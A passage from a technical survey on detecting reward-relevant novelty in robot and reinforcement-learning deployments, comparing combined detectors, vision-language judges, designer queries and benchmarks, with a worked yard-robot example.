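This would still work only if the second model's input or encoder preserves wetness. The recorded comparisons must also exclude cement scored by the designed reward, or the second model would be trained to ignore cement. Training and calibration should include dusk and other changes the designer knows to be harmless. The robot could collect the new pairs safely by photographing the yard and planning routes without driving them, but it would have to wait for up to five more models to train.

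## Combining several representations

Detectors that catch wet cement tend to flag dusk as well, so a robot could pair one with a detector that ignores dusk but tends to miss the cement. It could stop when either detector raises an alarm or only when both do. It could also have a person or another model check alarms from the more sensitive detector to judge whether the novelty matters.

### Either or both

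Suppose a broad detector, built on features not shaped by any task, flags 20% of nuisance changes and 90% of unmentioned harms such as wet cement. A detector trained on the task flags 2% of the nuisance changes and 10% of the harms. If the two detectors err independently and flag a given change with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, at least one flags it with probability $1-(1-p_1)(1-p_2)$ and both flag it with probability $p_1p_2$.

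| Alarm rule | Nuisance changes flagged | Unmentioned harms flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Broad detector alone | 20% | 90% |
| Task-trained detector alone | 2% | 10% |
| Either | 21.6% | 91% |
| Both | 0.4% | 9% |

Requiring both detectors to raise an alarm removes almost all false alarms, but it also misses every harm that the task-trained detector misses. The combination can't catch more harms than the weaker detector catches alone, so here it catches at most 10%, however the two detectors' errors are related.

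The "either" rule is hardly better than the broad detector alone in this example. It is more useful when the second detector uses information that the first lacks. For example, the drone's cost monitor reacted to wind that the depth image did not show.

The choice between the two rules depends on how common harms are and how bad it is to miss one. With 100 nuisance changes for every unmentioned harm, switching from "both" to "either" adds about 21 false alarms per harm and raises the chance of catching the harm by 82 percentage points. The switch is worthwhile if missing a harm is more than about 26 times as bad as a false alarm.

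The rules also need different thresholds. If each detector has a false-alarm rate of at most $\delta$ in familiar conditions, the "both" rule stays within $\delta$, but the "either" rule can reach $2\delta$. A designer who wants at most 5% from the "either" rule can allow each detector 2.5%, but these stricter thresholds will miss some novelty that 5% thresholds would detect.

An "either" rule fails if one of its detectors flags almost everything. In *PREFAIL*, Shangguan, Chitale and colleagues (2026) tested several novelty scores on a robot that carries a box on a flat plate at top speed. The scores caught every failure, but their precision was only 0.37 to 0.51 because they flagged practically every run. Such a detector would stop the robot on nearly every run under an "either" rule and add almost nothing to the other detector under a "both" rule.

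### Robots that monitor their features and plans

The pretrained domain filter used an "either" rule for images, and *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) applies the same rule to robot arms. One of its detectors computes a Mahalanobis distance on the last-layer features of a vision-language-action model. The other compares successive plans. The robot plans a sequence of movements, carries out the first few and plans again, so consecutive plans overlap. If the overlapping parts keep differing, the robot is probably having trouble.

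Neither detector needs examples of failure, and together they add about 1 millisecond to the 77 milliseconds the π0.5 model takes to plan. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve for π0.5 on six real tasks, with about 80 runs each.

| Task | Feature distance | Plan consistency | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| Drawer | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| Cups | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
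| Kitchen | 0.62 | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| Stacking | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Mixer | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.79 |

Seligmann and colleagues favour the combination because neither detector does well on every task and feature distance usually reacts sooner. But plan consistency alone averages 0.83 over these tasks, while the combination averages only 0.77. On a smaller model, X-VLA, both averages are about 0.94. When an alarm from either detector counts, the extra false alarms from adding a noisier detector can outweigh the extra detections.

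FIPER uses the "both" rule. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, combine random network distillation on the policy's image features with a measure of how uncertain the policy is about what to do. At each step they sample $B$ plans of $H$ actions each and add up the estimated entropy $\hat E$ of the actions proposed for each future moment:

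$$s_A = \sum_{i=0}^{H-1} \hat E\big(a^{(1)}_{t+i},\dots,a^{(B)}_{t+i}\big)$$

FIPER uses entropy because variance would penalize harmless choices. When a robot can pass an obstacle on the left or the right, its plans lie far apart, so their variance is high, but their entropy stays low if each plan clearly belongs to one of the two routes. FIPER sums each score over a short window of recent steps and raises an alarm only if both sums exceed their thresholds at the same time.

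Their tests covered three simulated tasks and two real ones, folding a rope and pushing a chair. They altered some scenes, for instance by changing the size of the blocks. The policy still succeeded in some of the altered scenes, so an alarm in those scenes counted as an error. The table compares the two rules under three ways of setting thresholds.

| Thresholds | Rule | Failures caught | Successes left alone |
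|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile at each moment | Both | 91% | 65% |
| | Either | 100% | 5% |
| Conformal band | Both | 72% | 84% |
| | Either | 98% | 18% |
| Constant | Both | 59% | 87% |
| | Either | 93% | 43% |

With the quantile thresholds, "both" reached a balanced accuracy of 78%, compared with 67% for the novelty score alone and 74% for action entropy alone. These figures may be somewhat optimistic, since Römer and colleagues chose the window lengths and the type of threshold based on results from the same tasks. The quantile thresholds also lack the guarantee on false alarms that the other two types have.

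Requiring both detectors to fire can catch far fewer failures than using either alone, as a later comparison on another robot shows. In *RAFAIL*, Schneider, Welte and Rayyes (2026) ran FIPER with a policy that has no single summary of the scene, so they averaged its many features or took the maximum of each. Action entropy alone caught 46.7% of failures. The novelty score alone caught 37.8% with averaging and 56.3% with the maximum, while FIPER caught 4.4% and 10.4%. If the detectors were independent, both would have fired in about 18% and 26% of the failed runs, but FIPER also requires them to fire at the same moment.

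Neither VLA-FAIL nor FIPER tests the pairing in the worked example, because both detectors in each system depend on the policy being monitored. A yard robot that has learned to take the shortest path would probably cross wet cement with steady plans and low entropy. FIPER would then raise no alarm even if its novelty score rose, and VLA-FAIL could detect the problem only if the policy's last layer still registered wetness. Seligmann and colleagues acknowledge that their system can miss failures in which features and actions both stay consistent, such as when the policy confidently ignores an instruction.

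### A judge of relevance

If a judge reviews the alarms of a broad detector, the robot stops only when the detector raises an alarm and the judge confirms it. This requires two positive answers, like "both" in the worked example, but the judge was not trained with the designed reward, so it need not share that reward's omissions.

*Failure Identification in Imitation Learning Via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* describes a system of this kind called FIDeL. It divides the camera image into patches and compares their features with those from successful demonstrations. When enough patches look unusual, a vision-language model receives the user's description of the task, the current frame, the matching frame from a demonstration and a heatmap of the unusual patches. The model classifies the anomaly as benign or as a failure. In a soldering task, for example, loose screws on the work surface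 are benign, while a dropped soldering iron is a failure. This filter dismissed a passer-by in the background, but in one soldering run it also dismissed a few correct alarms.

*Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) presents AESOP, a system designed for hazards that a robot's control objective omits. In the paper's example, an aircraft could land on a building, but the building is on fire. A fast detector uses a small language model's features to compare a description of the scene with descriptions of past scenes. If it finds no similar scene, a larger model determines whether to continue or fall back on a safe alternative, such as landing in a field.

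They tested the larger model on written descriptions of anomalies that an air taxi might meet, some harmless and some dangerous.

| Judge | Dangerous anomalies flagged | Harmless anomalies flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 97% | 54% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, reasoning first | 82% | 28% |
| GPT-4 | 65% | 6% |
| GPT-4, reasoning first | 89% | 10% |

These models are several generations old, so their rates are weak evidence of what a judge could do today, but they can still be used in the worked example. If GPT-4's rates with reasoning carried over to the yard and did not depend on which changes the broad detector had flagged, the robot would stop for $0.2 \times 0.10 = 2\%$ of nuisance changes and $0.9 \times 0.89 = 80\%$ of unmentioned harms. It would have the same false-alarm rate as the task-trained detector and eight times its detection rate.

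A judge takes time, however. In the tests by Sinha and colleagues, the fast detector's language model took 0.03 seconds on the drone's computer, while GPT-4 took 19 seconds on average to reason through an answer over the network. A drone flying at 2.5 metres per second would cover 47 metres in that time. *RC-NF* (2026) also objects that delays of several seconds in such monitors hinder timely intervention. PREFAIL directly measures how late an alarm can come and still be useful. Shangguan and colleagues replayed failed runs with an emergency stop at different moments until they found the last one at which stopping still kept the box on the plate.

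AESOP plans for the judge's delay. As soon as the fast detector raises an alarm, the robot follows a path that keeps every available fallback within reach until the judge's time limit runs out. In 500 simulated flights with a limit of 1.5 seconds, the drone always reached the fallback that the judge chose. A planner that ignored the delay did so in 23% of flights. The guarantee does not cover the quality of the judge's choice.

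Sentinel, the system Agia (2026) describes in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, uses two detectors for failures of different urgency. A fast check on whether successive plans agree detects erratic movement, which can break things and needs a quick response. A slower vision-language model uses video to assess whether the robot is making progress on its task, since a stalled robot can wait. Either detector can stop the robot, and together they detected over 97% of failures in simulated and real tasks.

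But Sentinel prompts its model to assess progress, so the model, like the task-progress detector, would miss a robot driving steadily through wet cement. The same model might well flag this if prompted to check whether the robot was about to damage anything.

### Relevance decided in advance

RAFAIL avoids the delay by consulting the vision-language model before deployment. The model looks at demonstrations, lists the objects that matter to the task and pairs them, such as gripper and cup or cup and bowl. It then compares short clips and ranks how important each pair is at different stages. The policy learns to predict each pair's importance, so the robot doesn't have to run the vision-language model while it works.

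For each pair $k$, RAFAIL computes a novelty score $s_k$ that takes the stage of the task into account, and it raises an alarm if some pair is both important and unusual:

$$\text{alarm} = \max_k\; \mathbf 1[\hat r_k > 0.5]\;\mathbf 1[s_k > \theta_k]$$

Here $\hat r_k$ is the predicted importance, between 0 and 1, and $\theta_k$ is the pair's threshold. An odd distance between cup and bowl would matter during pouring but might not while the gripper is still reaching for the cup.

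Schneider and colleagues tested this on 178 runs of three real tasks: placing an object in a bowl, setting a fallen cup upright, and pouring a ball from a cup. They moved objects and put unrelated ones in the background. The table shows what the importance predictions contributed.

| Use of importance | Failures caught | Successes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| As a gate, as in the formula | 58.5% | 11.6% |
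| As a weight on the novelty score | 37.8% | 0% |
| None | 85.9% | 69.8% |

The gated version had a balanced accuracy of 73.4%, compared with 65.2% for the best competing method, action entropy. Only 43 runs succeeded, so the false-alarm rates are rough estimates. The gate can only remove alarms, and in the pouring task it removed only correct ones, so detection fell from 91.7% to 81.3% while the false-alarm rate stayed at 16.7%.

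Deciding relevance in advance also limits what the robot can detect. The pairs come from successful demonstrations, so an object that never appeared in them belongs to no pair and has no novelty score. Schneider and colleagues say RAFAIL may miss failures involving such objects. In a yard without cement, the model would have listed the robot, the platform and perhaps the path, but not cement. A judge that runs after an alarm can at least examine the new object.

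### How a judge can be wrong

A vision-language model's judgments of relevance depend partly on its training data and partly on its instructions. The training data probably include enough about building sites and laundry for it to flag wheel tracks in wet cement or a green towel about to go into bleach. The designed reward lacks this general knowledge. But the intended reward depends on what a particular designer wants. If she has poured a test slab that she will break up tomorrow, tracks in it do no harm. If she is growing a patch of weeds for a botany class, a model judging a mowing robot's work may classify the patch as overgrown lawn.

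The judge's instructions can reflect the designer's omissions. A task description such as "park on the platform as quickly as possible" restates the designed reward in words, so a judge that applies it literally will classify the cement as irrelevant. Asking about property damage makes the judge more useful, but the designer has to think of it first. A broad question, such as whether a careful person would want to know about the change, doesn't require the designer to anticipate the specific harm, but it produces more false alarms.

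A judge also can't assess what its input leaves out. In AESOP's tests on a real drone, an object detector turned the camera image into phrases such as "on the red box", and the language model received only the text. A similar detector in the yard might report "cement" without "wet". FIDeL's judge does receive the image, but only if the number of unusual patches reaches the user's threshold for an alarm.

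### Asking the designer

The designer can answer questions that a judge can only guess at. After an alarm shows her an example, she can also add a feature that she left out of the designed reward. But she can attend to only a limited number of questions. If there were 100 nuisance changes and one unmentioned harm a day, the broad detector in the worked example would send her about 21 questions, 4% of which would concern a real harm. If a judge with GPT-4's rates screened the questions first, she would get about three a day, and 29% would concern a real harm.

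Whether the yard robot should ask also depends on the size of the possible loss. Crossing the wet cement reduces its intended reward by 20 points. If the robot would otherwise drive on, and her answer would always prevent the loss, asking saves an average of about 0.9 points straight after the broad detector's alarm and 5.7 points after the judge upholds it. If interrupting her reduces the reward by 2 points, the robot should ask only about alarms that the judge upholds. If the possible loss is 1,000 points, it should ask about every alarm from the broad detector.

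She could also check some of the alarms that the judge dismisses, but this would reveal its mistakes slowly. The judge would dismiss about 18 alarms a day, and about one every ten days would be a real harm. If she reviewed one dismissed alarm in twenty, she would find a real harm about once every 200 days. Testing the judge on staged examples, such as photographs of wet cement from another site, would reveal its mistakes sooner, but only for harms that someone had thought to stage.

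The form of the question also matters. If the robot sends a photograph captioned "Is this normal?", the person answering may quickly say yes, and wet cement can look much like dry cement on a small screen. Marking the unusual patch and showing the two routes the robot is considering would help her see what depends on her answer. If she chooses the detour, she can add cement to the designed reward, which makes it a mentioned feature. If she says that autumn leaves don't matter, the robot can add those scenes to its familiar data and stop asking about them. Adding them is risky if the label covers more than the leaves, because a photograph of leaves on wet cement could make the cement look familiar too.

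The robot also needs something harmless to do until the designer replies. AESOP's guarantee relies on a known upper limit to the judge's delay, and there is no such limit when the judge is a designer who may be asleep. A yard robot can stand still while it waits. A drone can hover only as long as its battery lasts, so it would have to land somewhere safe and ask from there.

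## Benchmarks that separate harmless changes from reward-relevant ones

A designer choosing among these detectors, alone or combined, would want to know how often each one needlessly stops the yard robot at dusk and how often it lets the robot drive through wet cement. Few published tests measure these rates. Most alter a scene, count every alarm in the altered scene as correct, and measure false alarms only in unaltered scenes. The drone test with harmlessly rearranged obstacles was an exception.

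A benchmark for whether a detector can separate harmless changes from reward-relevant ones would use matched episodes, which start identically and differ in one feature, so that any difference in the detector's score comes from that feature. It would measure harm with an intended reward hidden from both the agent and the detector. Developers would not be able to tune the detector on this reward either, because it would reveal what the designer forgot, which nobody knows for a real robot. The benchmark would also score mentioned features, unmentioned features, spurious correlates and nuisance features separately, because a detector that does well on one kind may fail on another.

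### OOD-RL-Bench

*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) compares eight detectors on LunarLander-v3, a simulation in which an agent has to land a spacecraft. The agent reads eight numbers, such as position, speed and tilt, and chooses among four engine commands. All the detectors learned from the same 30 unaltered runs, then scored 20 altered runs for each of nine anomalies. Each altered run lasted up to 500 steps, and the anomaly started at step 166.

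Every altered run has an unaltered twin with the same random seed, and the AUROC compares the two runs' scores over the same time steps. Without this matching, a detector can look good merely because its score rises during every landing. A detector that measures how fast nearby trajectories drift apart reached an AUROC of 0.812 even when Mittag and colleagues labelled the later part of unaltered runs as anomalous. On the real anomalies, matching lowered its average AUROC from 0.901 to 0.539.

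The table gives averages over the nine anomalies. FPR@95 here is the share of unaltered steps flagged when the threshold catches 95% of altered ones. The delay can be at most 334 steps.

| Detector | AUROC | FPR@95 | Delay in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamics ensemble (PEDM) | 0.874 | 37.8% | 272 |
| Time-series features | 0.839 | 38.4% | 49 |
| Kernel density | 0.730 | 60.9% | 163 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.720 | 64.2% | 132 |
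| Autoencoder | 0.705 | 66.8% | 130 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.649 | 74.3% | 109 |
| Trajectory divergence | 0.539 | 74.2% | 262 |
| Cumulative sum | 0.495 | 80.6% | 146 |

The dynamics ensemble predicts the next state from the current state and action, and its score is the smallest error among many sampled predictions. It had the highest AUROC for detecting altered steps but raised its alarms latest, because its threshold was the highest score on held-out familiar data. Choosing a detector by AUROC alone would therefore favor one that often raises an alarm near the end of the run or not at all.

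No detector was best for every anomaly.

| Anomaly | Added | Best detector | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise | After the run | Time-series features | 0.999 |
| Readings that drop to zero | After the run | Time-series features | 0.998 |
| Readings shuffled in time | After the run | Time-series features | 0.999 |
| Sudden shift in all readings | After the run | Kernel density | 0.997 |
| Delayed readings | After the run | Dynamics ensemble | 0.697 |
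| Stuck engine command | During the run | Kernel density | 0.919 |
| Exaggerated motion | During the run | Dynamics ensemble | 0.927 |
| Exaggeration that grows gradually | During the run | Dynamics ensemble | 0.869 |
| Exaggeration only when the main engine fires | During the run | Dynamics ensemble | 0.636 |

The labels mark every step after the onset as anomalous, whether or not the anomaly affects the landing. For five of the anomalies, Mittag and colleagues edited the recorded readings after the run, so the agent never acted on the changes and the flight was unaffected. The best detectors averaged 0.938 on these five and 0.838 on the four that did affect the flight. A real sensor fault would reach the agent and might make it crash, so the five are not harmless in general, but the benchmark measures only how detectable they are.

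Mittag and colleagues also varied the strength of the exaggerated motion. The dynamics ensemble's AUROC rose from 0.608 at a severity of 0.1 to 0.927 at 0.8. They do not report the agent's return at each severity, so it is unclear whether the weak faults that the detector tends to miss reduce the return. The stored runs include the reward at every step, so anyone could add labels for lost return. Those labels would measure only the designed reward, because LunarLander has no other reward.

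Mittag and colleagues present the results as a worked example of their framework, using one trained agent in one environment. The rankings may therefore differ in other environments or for other agents, especially those that use images.

### Earlier benchmarks for agents

Two benchmarks from 2021 took the agent's performance into account when choosing test cases. In *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2021) altered two physical simulations, Cartpole and Pendulum, and added noise or blur to the images in the game Pong. In Cartpole, for example, gravity ranged from a tenth to ten times its usual value. They ran a trained agent in every variant and tested detectors only on the variants in which it failed.

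Every novel case in that benchmark is therefore harmful to the agent. The detectors were never tested on the variants in which the agent still succeeded, which would have made good harmless controls. The headline scores also come from the best of several trials. An ensemble reached an AUROC of 0.993 on a Cartpole variant with a longer pole, but averaged 0.883 over five trials. On Pendulum, the best score of any method was 0.727.

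*Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection* (Danesh and Fern, 2021) covers seven environments with eight anomalies each. Four anomalies affect the sensors, such as drift or a reading stuck at zero, and four affect the dynamics, such as wind or changed gravity. Each environment comes with 10,000 normal runs, and each anomaly with 1,000 altered ones. Danesh and Fern avoided changes that make the agent fall or crash immediately, because those are trivial to detect and leave no time to act.

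They also published the agent's average return under each anomaly, so harm can be compared with ease of detection. Each figure in the table is an average over the four anomalies of one type, and the AUROC is also averaged over four kinds of predictive model.

| Environment | Return lost, sensors | AUROC, sensors | Return lost, dynamics | AUROC, dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 13% | 0.93 | 18% | 0.81 |
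| LunarLander | 31% | 0.92 | 51% | 0.80 |
| Hopper | 29% | 0.95 | 43% | 0.79 |
| Ant | 34% | 0.96 | 39% | 0.77 |

In all seven environments, changes in the dynamics reduced the agent's reward more on average and were harder to detect. A designer who assumed that easily detected changes were the more dangerous ones would be wrong here. The detectors also flagged roughly 10% of normal time steps, a rate that Danesh and Fern want to reduce by orders of magnitude.

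These experiments again use the designed return, so harm labels based on it would miss the wet cement and the blue tarpaulin, as the cost monitor did.

Nasvytis and colleagues had a different objection to the 2021 benchmarks. A smudge on a lens causes errors that persist from one step to the next, but the earlier tests used noise that was independent at each step, or changes such as altered gravity that did not vary over time. Their own scenarios generate noise from its past values:

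$$Y_t = \phi\,Y_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$$

where $\varepsilon_t$ is fresh random noise. The agent trains with uncorrelated noise, for which $\phi = 0$. Partway through a test run, the noise becomes correlated while its size stays the same, so a detector cannot succeed just by noticing that noise is present. In a variant, each value depends on the one two steps earlier. The noise affects the observations in the ARNO scenarios and the state in the ARNS scenarios, while ARTS consists of the noise alone.

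Their detector, DEXTER, computes a large set of statistics for each state variable over the last ten steps and scores them with isolation forests. It had the highest AUROC in 30 of 32 settings. On the pure noise series it scored 0.89 and 0.83, while PEDM scored 0.51 and 0.50, because a model that predicts one step ahead is barely sensitive to a change in correlation. A version of DEXTER that adds up scores over time needed 13 steps to detect one kind of correlated noise on Cartpole, while PEDM with the same rule needed 133.

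Among ordinary physical changes, such as a constant push or altered body mass, DEXTER beat PEDM on nine of ten minor ones and lost on nine of ten severe ones. DEXTER's AUROC was usually lower for the severe version of a change. When noise in Cartpole's actions went from minor to severe, for example, DEXTER's AUROC fell from 0.75 to 0.55, while PEDM's rose from 0.66 to 0.98. Nasvytis and colleagues attribute the pattern to the longer window that DEXTER needs to compute its statistics, and suggest combining the two detectors.

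Nasvytis and colleagues label their noise levels by lost reward, using the same three levels as DEEDEE's tests. Those losses are for the uncorrelated noise present from the start of a run, not for the switch to correlated noise that the detector has to find. The labels therefore don't show how much reward the agent loses because of the anomaly itself, and the same caution applies to DEEDEE's results.

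### Suites that supply half of the test

Benchmarks for robust control can supply the harmless changes. *The Distracting Control Suite* (Stone, Ramirez and colleagues, 2021) adds camera movement, new object colours and video backgrounds to six simulated tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite. Researchers can adjust the intensity of each distraction separately, from barely visible to severe. The physics stays the same, so a detector of reward-relevant shifts should not flag a change at any intensity.

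But the best agents trained without distractions lost half their score at 20% of the maximum camera change or 60% of the maximum colour change. Blending less than 10% of an unfamiliar video into the background had the same effect. As with the repainted houses, an alarm about such a change would be useful even though the reward doesn't need revising. A benchmark has to record the effects on performance and on the reward separately, or it will count such an alarm as simply right or simply wrong.

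Distractions also interact. In one setting with mild distractions, an agent trained with them kept 80% of its score under camera movement alone, 97% under new colours alone and 87% under new backgrounds alone. If the effects were independent, it would have kept 68% under all three, but it kept only 42%. Tests that change one feature at a time are needed to identify what a detector reacts to, but they don't predict how the detector or the agent will respond to several changes at once.

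*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) similarly tests vision-language-action models by varying the light, background, camera position, sensor noise, wording of the instruction, starting pose of the robot and layout of the objects. According to *See What Matters* (2026), the suite divides these seven dimensions into 21 components and sorts tasks into five difficulty levels by how many of four models complete them. Tasks that all four complete could serve as harmless controls.

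The same change can harm one model much more than another. New lighting lowered the success rate of OpenVLA-OFT from 97.1% to 85.8%, but that of the older OpenVLA from 76.5% to 4.4%. Fei and colleagues attribute much of the difference to OpenVLA-OFT's wrist camera, whose close-up view changes little with the light. Newer models do better still. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) reports 98.3% success in new lighting and 69.7% with a moved camera. Benchmark labels based on how much a change harms performance therefore go out of date as agents improve, unlike labels based on the reward.

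The layout dimension needs to be split before it can serve as a nuisance test, because a new layout may add irrelevant objects or move the target. The target's position matters to the task, so moving it changes a mentioned feature. Several models coped well with extra objects but did much worse when the target moved.

Fei and colleagues also changed the goal without changing the scene. They replaced the instruction "pick up the alphabet soup" with "pick up the tomato sauce", changed the task's goal to match, and left both objects where they were. Success fell almost to zero, because the models tended to carry out the old task. An image-based detector would score the first camera frame as perfectly familiar, even though the goal was new. The lighting test does the reverse, changing the pixels but not the reward. However, the designed and intended rewards both follow the new instruction, so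 the pair of tests does not cover omissions from the designed reward.

Detectors built on learned features react strongly to changes that preserve the task. In *SEVI* (2026), a robot inserted a USB plug while the experimenters added unfamiliar objects, rearranged the cable and altered the surroundings. The goal and the definition of safety stayed the same, but the distance from the training data in feature space rose from an average of about 1.2 to more than 8.5. The experimenters wanted a large shift to test whether their safety predictor stayed reliable. A detector using the same distance with a threshold of 5 would have stopped the robot every time.

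Lavaland is a model for the half of the test that requires a hidden intended reward, because its experimenters knew the penalty for lava and the robot did not. The preference-learning tasks of Tien and colleagues also have a true reward that the learner never sees. Both measured what an agent did under a flawed reward, but neither tested whether a novelty detector would have warned the agent.

None of these suites joins the two halves, and neither does a recent attempt to organize the field. In *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) classify shifts by which part of the interaction changes: the starting states, the observations, how the agent's actions are carried out, the dynamics or the reward. They find that the ranking of methods depends on which part changed, and argue that claims of robustness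 should name the parts tested. But wet cement, a blue tarpaulin and a distant platform all change the yard robot's starting state, so this classification groups them together.

### A protocol for the yard robot

The benchmark could start from ordinary daytime trips in the training yard. For each trip, the experimenters build copies with the same start and random seed, and change one feature in each. A planner chooses the route that maximizes the designed reward $10b - d$, so any loss comes from the reward and not from poor driving. The detector receives the camera images, the designed reward and the planned route. Only the experimenters have the intended reward $5p - d - 20c$, which they use to compute regret. As before, $d$ is the distance between the platform and where the robot parks. The platform fills half the camera frame ($b = 0.5$), so parking on it earns 5 under both formulas.

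Each feature that can do harm needs a harmless version too.

| Kind of feature | Harmful version | Regret | Harmless version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioned | Platform 40 metres away | Ask the designer | Platform 16 metres away |
| Spurious correlate | Blue tarpaulin 2 metres from the platform | 7 | Same tarpaulin 12 metres from the platform |
| Unmentioned | Wet cement on the path | 20 | Wet cement beside the path |
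| Nuisance | None | 0 | Dusk |

The near tarpaulin fills the frame, so parking on it earns a designed reward of 10 − 2 = 8 but an intended reward of −2, which is 7 points below the platform's 5. The far tarpaulin is harmless because parking on it earns a designed reward of 10 − 12 = −2, so the robot chooses the platform. A detector that flags both tarpaulins equally readily is responding to the blue without accounting for its effect on the route. The designer has to judge the distant platform herself, since the two formulas give the same reward at 40 metres but she may not want the robot to go that far.

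If the robot used a learned policy instead of the planner, the experimenters would need to train a second policy in the same way on the intended reward. If both policies fail at dusk, the darkness has impaired the robot's skill. If only the policy trained on the designed reward fails, the reward is the more likely cause.

Suppose we run two detectors on the test, one that reacts only to light and one that reacts mostly to what lies on the ground. The test has 1,000 unaltered trips and 1,000 altered ones, most of them set at dusk because dusk is easy to simulate. The scores in this table are invented for illustration.

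| Change | Share of altered trips | AUROC, light detector | AUROC, ground detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dusk | 70% | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Distant platform | 10% | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Blue tarpaulin near the platform | 10% | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Wet cement on the path | 10% | 0.50 | 0.94 |
| All changes pooled | 100% | 0.85 | 0.59 |

The pooled AUROC is the average of the separate ones, weighted by the share $w_k$ of each change:

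$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}} = \sum_k w_k\,\mathrm{AUROC}_k$$

For the light detector this is $0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.85$. The detector that never detects cement gets a much higher pooled score than the one that nearly always does. Changing only the mix of altered trips would reverse the ranking.

Labelling trips by regret corrects this. With the distant platform left out, the tarpaulin and cement trips are positives, and the dusk and unaltered trips are negatives. The light detector scores every dusk trip higher than any harmful one, so its AUROC falls to $1000 \times 0.5 / 1700 = 0.29$. The ground detector reaches 0.92 if it scores dusk trips the same way as unaltered ones.

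Regret labels alone are not enough if light and harm are correlated in the test data. Suppose 90% of the harmful trips and 10% of the harmless ones take place at dusk. The light detector then reaches an AUROC of 0.90 without using any information about cement or tarpaulins. The experimenters can prevent this by staging every harmful and harmless version both in daylight and at dusk. This also shows whether a detector that finds cement at noon still finds it in poor light.

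Each of the separate scores also needs to be based on enough trips. With 20 trips per change, as in OOD-RL-Bench, a measured alarm rate of 50% has a standard error of about 11 percentage points, compared with 2.5 points for 400 trips. Each trip should count once, because consecutive frames from one drive are too similar to be independent evidence. An alarm should count as a detection only if it comes while the robot can still stop before the cement.

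Once such a benchmark is public, every developer will know to look for the features its designed reward omits, such as cement. The organizers would have to keep some omitted features secret and replace them after use, preferably with ones chosen by people who have not seen the detectors. For example, the robot might damage seedlings in one round and block a fire exit in the next, while the designed reward stays the same.
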